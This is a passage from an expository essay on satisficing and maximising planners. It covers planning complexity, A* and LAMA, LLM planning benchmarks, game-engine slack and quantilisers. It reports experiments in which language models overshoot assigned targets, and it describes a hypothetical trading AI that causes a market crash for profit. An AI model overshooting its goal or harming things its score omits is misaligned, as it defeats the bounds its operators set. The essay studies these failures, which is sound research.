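In MAX-3SAT, a quite different problem, a planner has to set many on-off switches to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Each condition, such as "the heating is on, or the fan is off, or the alarm is on", involves three different switches and holds if at least one has the right setting. If the planner tosses a coin for each switch, the probability that all three settings are wrong is 1/8, so coin tosses satisfy 7/8 of the conditions (87.5%) on average.

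Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the conditions above 7/8, even when some choice of settings would satisfy them all. A satisficer with a threshold of 87% can choose settings by tossing coins and will soon finish. With a threshold of 90%, it may search for an impractically long time, and a computer that is 1,000 times faster may hardly help. But Håstad's result is about the worst cases. Many sets of conditions that come up in practice are much easier, and a good program can often satisfy all of them.

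### Moving blocks

Planning researchers often use the blocks world as a test. Towers of blocks stand on a table with plenty of room, and a robot arm moves one block at a time from the top of a tower to the table or to the top of another tower. The aim is to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

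A simple method quickly finds a plan at most twice as long as the shortest. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, isn't where the goal requires it to be. The planner first moves all misplaced blocks to the table, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Any plan has to move each misplaced block at least once, and this method moves each one at most twice.

Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is a tower with A on C and C on D. Only A is misplaced, so the best plan takes one move, straight onto C. The simple method puts A on the table first and takes two moves.

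A planner could easily learn that shortcut, but it doesn't work when blocks are in each other's way. Suppose the goal is instead to have A on D and C on B. A can't go onto D until C is off it, and C can't go onto B until A is off it. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. One of the two blocks has to be put on the table first, so the shortest plan takes three moves, while the simple method takes four.

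The shortest plan is easy to find when there are no deadlocks. If there is only one, it doesn't matter which block the planner sets aside to break it. In larger problems, deadlocks overlap, and setting aside one well-chosen block may break several of them. With 40 blocks to choose from, there are about a trillion ways to decide which ones to set aside. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, traced the difficulty to deciding which of several actions would best help with several goals at once.

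How hard the best plan is to find doesn't determine how much better it is than a good one. For example, suppose a tower of 100 blocks has to move from one base block to another and keep the same order. The bottom block has to arrive first, so the 99 blocks above it must all go to the table and then move again. The shortest plan takes 199 moves, and the simple method takes 200. A planner asked for any plan up to twice the shortest length can always use the simple method, but depending on the task, its plan may be almost as short as the best one or twice as long.

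Extra speed doesn't change the plan that the simple method produces. It helps only if the planner uses the time it saves to look for improvements, and even then it may not find them all in a large problem with many overlapping deadlocks.

Sliding-tile puzzles have a similar gap. In the best-known version, the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty space. Ratner and Warmuth proved that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard for frames of any width *n*. But people can solve these puzzles by putting the tiles in place one after another. There are about *n*² tiles, and each has to travel at most about 2*n* squares, so the number of moves grows roughly with *n*³. A frame twice as wide takes about eight times as many moves.

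### Searching with an estimate

A general-purpose planner has no special method for blocks or tiles. It starts from the current state of the world, works out which states each action would lead to, and continues until it reaches the goal. To decide where to look next, it uses a heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the cost of getting from a given state to the goal. The classic algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), works as follows:

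1. Make a list that contains only the starting state.
2. Give each state on the list a score *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of reaching it and *h* is the estimated cost from there to the goal.
3. Take the state with the lowest score off the list. If it is the goal, stop and return the plan that led to it.
4. Otherwise, add all the states that one action can reach from it, and go back to step 2.

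If the estimates are never too high, A* returns an optimal plan. Weighted A* uses the score *f* = *g* + *wh*, where the weight *w* is greater than 1. This favors states that seem close to the goal, so the search usually finishes sooner. Greedy search ignores the cost so far, *g*, and uses only *h*.

Suppose a driver can reach the coast through Ashby, which is 4 miles away and 6 miles from the coast, or through Barton, which is 2 miles away and 5 miles from the coast. The estimated remaining distance is 1 mile from Ashby, which is much too low, and 5 miles from Barton, which is correct.

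| Search | Score of Ashby | Score of Barton | Score of the coast via Ashby | Route returned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5 | 7 | 10 | Barton | 7 |
| Weighted A*, *w* = 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 10 | Barton | 7 |
| Weighted A*, *w* = 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | Ashby | 10 |
| Greedy | 1 | 5 | 0 | Ashby | 10 |

All four searches try Ashby first and reach the coast from there. The first two then try Barton, because its score is lower than 10, and find the cheaper route. The other two stop without trying Barton.

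If the estimates are never too high, any plan that weighted A* returns costs at most *w* times as much as the best one, a guarantee that greedy search lacks. Until weighted A* finishes, at least one state on the best plan is always on the list, with a score of at most *w* times that plan's cost. The search would take that state off the list before accepting a plan that cost more than that. With *w* = 1.2, for example, the plan costs at most 20% more than the best, even though the search doesn't determine the best plan's cost.

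### Perfect and almost perfect estimates

If A* has perfect estimates of the distance to the goal and breaks ties in favour of states closer to the goal, it examines only the states along one optimal plan. This supports the idea that a powerful planner's first plan will be near-optimal.

But almost perfect estimates are much less useful. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger show that in several standard test problems, the number of states A* must examine grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if the estimates are off by no more than a small constant. Earlier theory had suggested that sufficiently accurate estimates would prevent this exponential growth. The test problems include some for which a specialised method can find the best plan quickly.

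One of their examples is Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. Suppose there are 20 balls, every action costs 1, and the planner's estimate of the remaining cost is always exactly 1 too low, except at the goal, where it is correct. The robot can take the balls in any order, so there are more than half a million different sets of balls it might have delivered partway through a best plan. In each of these states, the cost so far plus the estimate is 1 below the cost of the best plan. A* has to examine every one before it can accept a finished plan, because any of them might lead to a plan that is cheaper by 1.

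With the same estimates, greedy search would go almost straight to the goal. Subtracting 1 from every estimate doesn't change their order, so greedy search would find a plan that is just as short. A* does the extra work only to prove that no shorter plan exists. A satisficer doesn't need this proof, so it can sometimes find the best plan with very little search, without establishing that it is the best. This relies on the errors all being the same. If they vary from state to state, they can lead greedy search to a longer plan.

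Helmert and Röger conclude that, in many applications, making the search much faster requires changing something other than the estimates. In Gripper, for example, a planner could detect that the balls are interchangeable and track only how many are in each room, which would reduce half a million sets to about ten. A planner that gets better at detecting such patterns can therefore find best plans that it couldn't find before, but extra speed or slightly better estimates may not be enough.

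### A planner that keeps going after its first plan

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes a program that won the satisficing track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. LAMA first uses greedy search to find any plan as quickly as possible. It then uses weighted A* to look for better plans, restarting from the initial state with a lower weight each time it finds one. It continues until it has searched everything or somebody stops it.

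One of LAMA's two estimates uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. For instance, any plan to send a parcel by lorry must at some point put the parcel on a lorry. The fewer landmarks a state still has to reach, the closer it probably is to the goal. LAMA's estimates can be too high, so its weights don't guarantee how close its plans are to the best. But Richter and Westphal found that the later rounds greatly improved the plans.

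The first plan's strengths depend on whether the estimates measure cost, such as money, or distance, which is the number of actions remaining. Chartering a plane may be the quickest plan to find because it takes only one action, even if four train journeys would cost much less. In some of the 2008 competition's domains (families of similar tasks), searches that ignored cost solved far more problems. Every entrant that considered cost, except LAMA, did worse than a baseline planner that ignored it.

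Cost estimates can be a poor guide when many actions have zero cost. In the Openstacks domain, only opening a new stack has a nonzero cost, so a state can be many actions from the goal and still have an estimated cost of zero. LAMA therefore combines estimated cost with estimated distance to the goal.

A satisficer that uses distance estimates and stops at its first plan may get close to the *shortest* plan as the estimates improve, but not necessarily to the one with the lowest cost. LAMA's later rounds can correct this because they use weighted A*, which includes the actual cost so far in its scores.

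### What planning competitions reward

Planning researchers use "satisficing" for any planner that doesn't guarantee the best plan, even one that goes on looking for a better plan until its time runs out. The competition's satisficing track rewards exactly that behaviour. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, describe how the organisers scored each task in the classical tracks, where actions have predictable effects:

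| Track | Time limit | Score for a task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 30 minutes | 1 for solving it optimally, 0 otherwise |
| Satisficing | 30 minutes | Cost of a reference plan ÷ cost of the planner's best plan |
| Agile | 5 minutes | 1 for any plan within a second, and less the longer the planner takes |

Suppose the reference plan costs 100. Within a second, a planner finds a plan that costs 150, and after ten minutes it finds one that costs 100. If it stops at the first plan, it gets full marks in the agile track but only 0.67 in the satisficing track. A satisficer in Simon's sense would be better suited to the cost-bounded track, where planners have to find a plan that costs less than a set limit. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) lists this track alongside the other three.

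The organisers of the 2023 International Planning Competition used the 2011 version of LAMA as a baseline in the satisficing and agile tracks. It scored 68.8 in the satisficing track, where the two winners, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, scored 71.9 and 71.8. No entrant beat it in the agile track, but the organisers didn't count the baseline as a competitor, so DecStar won that prize. The 2026 competition uses the same three tracks for problems that involve numerical quantities.

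The winner of the optimal track, Ragnarok, found the best plan for 77 of 140 tasks. A baseline that searched without estimates solved 50. That was more than several sophisticated entrants solved, partly because half the entrants had poor support for a feature that one of the seven domains required. Even so, Ragnarok's small margin over the baseline is consistent with Helmert and Röger's argument that better estimates bring only limited gains when a planner has to prove that its plan is the best.

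In one new domain, planners had to map quantum circuits onto real hardware. According to Taitler and colleagues, its tasks seem fairly easy to solve, but optimal or near-optimal solutions are still hard to find. Yet the highest score for this domain in the satisficing track was 19.7 out of 20, so the best entrants' plans were nearly as good as the reference plans. The reference plans were optimal for most of the competition's tasks but not all, so a high score doesn't prove that a plan was close to the best possible.

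It's also hard to tell whether planners' solutions have moved closer to the optimum over the years. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 planners from competitions between 1998 and 2023 on the same modern hardware. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 tasks, the best from 2000 solved 537, the 2011 version of LAMA solved 781, and Levitron solved 953. This is clear progress, but the paper compared only the number of tasks solved, not the quality of the plans, because many of the early planners didn't aim for high-quality plans.

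### Language models as planners

Language models can now solve many of these formal problems without special planning software. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three models 360 new tasks from eight competition domains and checked their plans with a separate program. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, and the planner LAMA, which the researchers stopped after its first round, solved 204. When they replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, GPT-5 solved only 152, while LAMA still solved 204. In a later version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the original tasks, while a competition-winning planner solved 234.

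In these tests any valid plan counted as a solution. Corrêa and colleagues report how long the plans were, some of them more than 500 steps, but don't compare them with the best known plans. So we can't tell from the increase from 205 to 245 tasks solved whether newer models produce plans closer to the optimum. They mention that in the blocks world the model often moved everything to the table first, as in the simple method that can double a plan's length. They also say optimal planning is harder and conventional planners are still ahead at it.

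Researchers can also have a language model write the heuristic for a conventional planner. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tests this with planners that follow supplied rules for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. In five of the seven domains it compares, the median plan length was the same for every heuristic. In the Rover domain, the model-written heuristics produced plans with a median length of 90 actions, the same as the best conventional heuristic, while the worst produced a median of 146. The comparison includes only problems that all the systems solved, so it leaves out the ones where their plans might have differed most.

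Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, compared Gemini 3 Pro's plans with the optimum on blocks-world problems for which they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. In the smallest problem of one series, block b3 had to go on top of block b16. There were seven blocks on b3 and three on b16. Lifting a block and putting it down counted as two steps, so the shortest plan took 22 steps, 20 to clear the ten blocks and two to move b3.

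The 33 problems in this series became steadily larger, with more and taller towers and more blocks to retrieve. Gemini solved 16 of them, always with the shortest possible plan, which in one case had 536 steps. With a limit of 60 seconds, LAMA solved only the first seven, and its plan for the seventh had 116 steps when 108 would have been enough. A version of A* with the same limit solved none.

The prompt asked only for a correct plan, but Gemini's published summary of its reasoning on one problem includes a check "to make sure the plan is optimized". This is some of the most direct evidence that a capable planner may look for the best plan when the task requires only a valid one. The evidence is weak, though, because the prompt also contained an example with an optimal plan, which Gemini may have taken as a model.

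The best plan was also unusually easy to find in these problems. No tower contained more than one of the blocks that Gemini had to retrieve, so there were no deadlocks, and uncovering each block in turn and stacking it in its place gives the shortest plan. Gemini used about 47 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan. Its effort on the plans it got right therefore grew in proportion to their length, rather than exponentially as it would in a search through all the alternatives.

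Bohnet and colleagues say that Gemini's plans changed abruptly from optimal to invalid as the problems got harder, but some of its plans were valid and not optimal. In a second series of problems, which added more and more towers of similar height, Gemini produced valid plans for 14 of 43 problems. Nine were optimal, and the other five were longer than optimal, in one case by 70%.

In a harder variant, each tower contained two of the required blocks, and the shortest plan involved moving some blocks straight to their final place instead of putting them on the table first. Some of the results were:

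| Towers | Shortest plan | Gemini 3 Pro | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 8 | 84 | 110 | 84 |
| 12 | 152 | 182 | 260 |
| 18 | 196 | 286 | 576 |
| 28 | 308 | 308 | none |
| 38 | 440 | 586 | none |

LAMA found the shortest plan for up to ten towers, but beyond that its plans quickly became much longer than necessary. With 18 towers, its plan was nearly three times the shortest length, although the simple blocks-world method would have needed at most 392 steps. Gemini produced valid plans for 18 of the 50 problems, and five of these plans were optimal. The other 13 were typically about 30% longer than necessary, which Bohnet and colleagues attribute to a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

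## What do game engines and language models do once a result is good enough?

When Gemini gives the shortest plan for a blocks-world problem, it is unclear whether the model proposed that plan straight away or searched for it before answering. This is easier to study in game engines, because researchers can switch off an engine's search and see how well it plays using only its first proposals.

### How good is an engine's first proposal?

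AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, combined a neural network with a tree search. The network gave each possible move a probability and estimated the chance of winning. The search used the network to explore how the game might continue, and usually picked a better move than the one the network rated most probable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports Elo ratings for the program with and without the search. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75% of games.

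| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

When AlphaGo Zero played its network's first proposals without search, it was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten the European champion. That would satisfy most people who asked for a good move. But it was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with search, a gap that means about one win in 200,000 games under the usual Elo formula.

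Ratings measure whole games, though, and a small weakness on each move adds up. A player with a 1% chance of making a losing mistake on each move has only a 37% chance of avoiding one for 100 moves. If the chance per move is 0.1%, that rises to 90%. So an engine that plays its first proposal without searching may choose close to the best move most of the time, yet lose almost every game to one that searches.

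AlphaGo Zero also used the search to train the network. It played millions of games against itself, and training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The network's first proposals caught up with what the search had found earlier, but the improved network then guided the search to even better moves. The gap between the proposals and the search's choices closes only when the search can no longer improve on the proposals.

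Programs can reach near-optimal play in small games. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so researchers can measure how far another program is from the optimum. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's, and the best of them matched MoHex when using a small search.

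Jones then varied the amount of search. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position. At that rate, cutting the search 500-fold would require about 200 times as much training.

This is good evidence that training can lead a network to propose first what it would otherwise have to search for. A satisficer built on a well-trained network might therefore accept a near-optimal plan without looking for one. But the training needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each added row and column. On that trend, perfect play on an 11×11 board would take about 49 times as much training as on a 9×9 board. How close the first proposal is to the optimum therefore depends on the size of the problem as well as the power of the planner.

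Jones also noticed that a program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of games. The same is true of a game in which the highest random number wins and one player draws twice as many numbers as the other. This suggests that having more computing power may be like drawing more candidate strategies and playing the best one, though Jones allowed that the match might be a coincidence.

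Later chess results show the same gap. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods.

| Engine | First proposal | Best estimated chance of winning, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
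| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the middle column, each engine uses its estimates of the chance of winning to choose among the legal moves, without looking further ahead. Leela's first proposals were much better than AlphaZero's, but not as good as AlphaZero's choices after a search. Search still added 566 points to Leela's rating, compared with 693 for AlphaZero. The networks differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra capability on the gap.

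Ruoss and colleagues' own networks allow a fairer comparison, because they differ mainly in size. The researchers had Stockfish, a very strong engine that searches, score every legal move in positions from 10 million games, then trained the networks to predict those scores. The networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters reached ratings of 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299. Stockfish reached 2,711 with the same time limit it had when scoring the moves.

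The largest network played at grandmaster level against people in fast online games. It narrowed the gap to Stockfish, but most of the improvement came with the first increase in size, and Ruoss and colleagues aren't sure that larger networks would close the rest of the gap. The network scores every legal move (about 30 in a typical position) and picks the best, rather than producing a single move directly.

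An engine's immediate judgement can occasionally be better than a conventional search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds the only drawing move in a position where one side can build a fortress, a defence that the opponent can't break through. According to the paper, the network detects such ideas where top engines miss them by calculating move by move.

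### When every winning move scores the same

All these engines are built to maximise something, but what they maximise has an upper limit. In most Go matches a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50, and AlphaGo Zero's reward was +1 for any win and −1 for any loss. AlphaGo became known for giving up points when it was ahead, which some spectators took for mistakes.

Suppose one move gives a 98% chance of winning, probably by one point, and another gives a 97% chance of winning by 20. An engine that scores only the chance of winning plays the first, giving up 19 points of margin to raise that chance by one percentage point. It is still maximising its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, rather than settling for a good enough result.

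When two moves give the same chance of winning, the one with the larger margin has no advantage, so the engine's choice depends on how it breaks ties or on tiny errors in its estimates.

KataGo, a later Go program, has a score term to prevent this. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that the term makes the program more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap. If *x* is the final difference in points, KataGo's utility is:

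*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* × *f*((*x* − *x₀*)/*b*)

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *c* sets how much the score matters, *b* is the width of the board, and *f* is an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards −1 and 1. At the start of each search, the program sets *x₀* to the score it expects.

For example, take *c* = 0.5, a 19×19 board, an expected lead of 10 points, and a rescaled arctangent for *f*:

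| Final lead | Extra points | Extra utility |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.43 |

Winning instead of losing adds 2 from the first part alone, so the score is secondary. The flattening curve also discourages the program from gambling on an unlikely but enormous win.

But KataGo moves the curve whenever its expected lead changes. If that lead reaches 30 points, the next 5 are again worth 0.08. The value of extra points levels off within each search, but over a whole game KataGo never reaches a lead at which extra points are worth nothing. According to Simon, people's standards rise in much the same way.

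### Wandering about in a won endgame

Chess has no points margin, but an engine can still win quickly or slowly. Early versions of Leela often took a very long time to win. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a forum post about version 0.24.1, a user reported that Leela crushed Stockfish in the middlegame and reached a won endgame. It then gave away pieces for nothing until the fifty-move rule was about to apply, when it played well and won. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

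This is one user's report, but Leela's developers knew about the problem and called the aimless moves "shuffling". In April 2020 another user asked on the project's forum how to improve the endgame play. Dietrich Kappe replied that the results were already good and only the aesthetics were not. He suggested using a conventional engine for the endgame, adding small bonuses for pleasing moves such as pawn advances, or using a new feature called the moves-left head.

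The announcement of Lc0 version 0.25 (Lc0, 2020) introduced a feature that lets the network predict how much longer the game will last, so the search can prefer a shorter route to a win. Haque and colleagues (2021), who tested Lc0 on endgames, list it among several additions to AlphaZero's original design. Karlson Pfannschmidt, who helped to train one of the networks that used it, wrote in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* that with suitable settings the engine would favour the quickest win and shuffle its pieces back and forth much less.

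When many moves all keep Leela's chance of winning at almost 100%, it shows no preference among them. Near the fifty-move limit, once another wasted move would turn the win into a draw, it plays precisely. We would expect this of a maximiser with a capped goal, because Leela scores only its chance of winning and wasted moves don't matter until they reduce it.

Ruoss and colleagues found similar indecision in their networks. It arose because, in training, they counted every position in which Stockfish had found a forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the mate would take. The networks also sorted chances of winning into 128 equal ranges, so several strong moves could fall in the top range. In one game against a person, a network could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five.

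Mate in five is still a win, but the network had no memory of its earlier moves, so it might switch to a different winning plan on each turn. Each extra move brought a small risk of a mistake, and the network sometimes drew or lost a game it had been certain to win.

Sally had a related problem in her game show, where applying her threshold again after the coin toss spoiled the strategy she needed. The chess network considers each move separately, and a series of good enough moves may never finish the game. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues checked whether the top five moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%. If they did and Stockfish agreed, the network played the one Stockfish preferred. So a stronger planner with a finer measure of success chose the move once the network's own scores were good enough.

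In all these cases, the slack was limited to what the developers left out of the score. AlphaGo's score didn't include the points margin and Leela's didn't include how long a win took, but both engines chose moves to maximize the chance of winning. When developers added points or moves to the score, the engines began to optimize those too.

Leela threw away its own pieces once it no longer needed them, because losing them did not lower its score, so this slack is not a form of restraint. A planner could do real damage in the same way if it controlled something people valued and its score omitted it. This is probably more common with stronger engines, because they reach a won position sooner and play more of the game with many moves tied for the top score.

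### One answer or a hundred

Language models choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Researchers therefore measure success in two ways. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* answers is. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then:

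pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Pass@1 measures how often the model's first proposal is acceptable, and pass@*k* for a large *k* measures how likely the model is to propose anything acceptable in many attempts.

Developers can improve both through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, argues that this training gives a model no new reasoning abilities, and that every line of reasoning the trained model uses was already present in the base model, the version before reinforcement learning.

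Training could improve a model's first answers without enabling it to solve any new problems. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 out of 100 problems, and no chance on the other ten. Training raises the chance to 80% on 60 of those 90, but the model loses the ability to solve the other 30.

| Answers per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
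| 1 | 9% | 48% |
| 10 | 59% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt but worse with a hundred. Training has led it to propose some solutions earlier and to stop proposing others. Yue and colleagues mention that Dang and colleagues had seen pass@*k* fall during reinforcement learning and not recover, though only with one small model on one set of mathematics problems.

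Researchers still dispute whether this is a general limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for curriculum training, in which developers give the model problems in a planned order. Whether a model goes beyond its base version may therefore depend on how developers choose the problems.

Training might also make a satisficer's *acceptable* answers better. Developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same tilt towards high scores as in the earlier model of better proposals, with *c* equal to 1/*β*.

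Suppose the model starts with a 90% chance of a wrong answer, an 8% chance of an adequate one and a 2% chance of an excellent one. Before rescaling, training multiplies the probability of an answer with the full reward by 36, and the probability of an answer with half the reward by 6, the square root of 36.

| Training | Wrong | Adequate | Excellent | Excellent, as a share of acceptable answers |
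|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 2% | 20% |
| Full reward for any acceptable answer | 20% | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Half reward for adequate, full for excellent | 43% | 23% | 34% | 60% |

A pass-or-fail reward raises the chance that the first answer is acceptable from 10% to 80%, but an acceptable answer is no more likely to be excellent than before. Graded rewards raise the share of acceptable answers that are excellent to 60%. Real training can differ from this ideal case. With a weak penalty, for example, a model might mostly repeat whichever acceptable answer it already gave most often, which would make excellent answers rarer.

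An improvement in pass@1 doesn't by itself show that a model is producing plans closer to the best one. Many mathematics tests can't show such a change at all, because an answer is either right or wrong.

Some models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text the model writes before answering. This process resembles a game engine's search, because the model may try an approach, find a mistake and try another, and so consider several answers before the user sees one. A higher setting can help it reach an acceptable answer. But if a test gives no credit for exceeding what the user asked for, we can't tell from higher scores whether the extra effort went into passing or into improving an answer that was already good enough.

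### Holding a quantity at a target

A more direct way to test restraint is to give a model a goal that it can overshoot. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step the model chose how much to add, then was shown the result and given a reward that fell if the quantity was too high or too low. In another task it had to control two independent quantities at once, each with a target of 100.

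Each model had ten trials of 100 steps. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. With two, they often did well for a while but then kept adding to one quantity long after it had passed its target.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then let the second one climb to a final value 227 above its target. In another, it added 15 units to a quantity already about 300 too high, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, although the correct action throughout was to add nothing and wait.

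Another task had two goods with diminishing returns and a limit of ten units per step. The best policy was to keep the two roughly in balance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided the units fairly evenly, then gave all ten to the first good at every step from the eleventh to the last. It ended with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. An explicit reminder to balance them improved the results, but some trials still failed.

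Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisers. The runs look similar, but the models weren't maximising their reward, since adding more made it fall. GPT-4o mini's additions also rose from 15 to 325 in steps of exactly five, and a planner trying to get as much as possible would have no obvious reason to start so low. The pattern looks more like a language model continuing a sequence of numbers, and the paper lists such self-imitation among its possible explanations. Others are that training makes models default to maximising when they are uncertain, and that developers combine rewards in ways that favour one goal over a balance. The experiment doesn't distinguish among these explanations.

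The paper also gives no overall failure rates. Its tables show trials that the researchers chose to illustrate the failures, so readers would have to calculate the rates from the raw data. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary of the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that some trials went well to the end, but that models rarely recovered once they had started to fail. They add that the failures began long before the models ran out of room for the history of the task.

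The summary also cites slot-machine experiments by Lee, Shin and colleagues, in which language models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. This is a warning for anyone who, like Armstrong, hopes that an AI could set a reasonable threshold for itself. However, the models gained control over both at the same time, so the targets may not have caused the additional bankruptcies.

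These tests show that a language model can understand a limited goal, pursue it successfully for a while and then far overshoot it. They don't show that the problem is worse in more capable models. Both models tested date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best. A stronger model might be better at keeping two numbers near 100, which would be the opposite of what the argument about powerful satisficers predicts.

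### The experiment that is missing

No published test from 2026 or earlier seems to give increasingly capable models the same request for a good enough plan and measure how much better their plans are than required. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could ask a series of models for any delivery route of at most 120 miles, where the shortest possible route is 100 miles, and tell them that going below 120 brings no benefit. They could then repeat the test at different effort settings.

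If stronger models' routes moved towards 100 miles, that would support the prediction that models satisfice less as they become more capable. If the routes stayed around 110 miles, stronger models would be finding acceptable plans more reliably without getting closer to the best one. If the routes lengthened towards 120 miles, that would suggest that the models had learned to do only as much as the request required.

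In Gemini's blocks-world test, the prompt included an optimal plan as an example, and the best plan was unusually easy to find. The researchers would need to avoid both weaknesses.

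## Can a planner be designed to stay at good enough?

A designer who wants a modest plan can add a rule for choosing among the acceptable plans, since a threshold doesn't determine which one a planner takes. Researchers have proposed picking at random from the better plans, taking the one that needs the least effort, and setting a maximum as well as a minimum for utility. Some of these rules are much better than others at keeping plans modest as planners get more capable.

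### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in 2015. It ranks the plans in its proposal distribution by utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of those plans at random. Among these, a plan with twice another's probability in the distribution is twice as likely to be picked.

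MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests basing the distribution on how likely a person would be to take each action. It mentions an AI that trades on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the distribution comes from human traders:

| Plan | Share of proposals | Profit | Chance at *q* = 0.1 | Chance at *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 0.01% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
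| Exploit price gaps between exchanges | 4.99% | $12 million | 49.9% | 99% |
| Buy undervalued shares | 15% | $8 million | 50% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | 30% | $5 million | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the money in cash | 50% | $0 | 0% | 0% |

A maximiser always causes the crash. At *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser keeps the top 10% of proposals. The first two plans account for 5%, and a third of the "undervalued shares" proposals fill the rest.

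No plan's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/*q*. If we multiply each plan's probability by the harm it does and add up the results, we get Taylor's bound:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the proposal distribution

A 0.1-quantiliser's plans do at most 10 times as much harm on average as plans drawn straight from the distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser's at most 100 times as much. This holds for any harm that the utility function leaves out, as long as the measure of harm is never negative. A harmful plan that comes up once in 10,000 proposals has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen at *q* = 0.01, and the quantiliser's designers don't need to know which plan it is.

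Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If all the harm comes from a single plan, a rule can only keep to the bound if it raises that plan's probability by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Since the designers don't know which plan it is, the limit has to apply to every plan. The quantiliser follows the best policy under this limit. It raises the probability of the highest-utility plan to its limit, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%.

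The guarantee relies on the distribution being mostly harmless. Ryan Carey defended this assumption in his 2019 post *when to use quantilization*, arguing that people may forget some failures when they write a reward function, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

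### Why maximising isn't usually a way to quantilise

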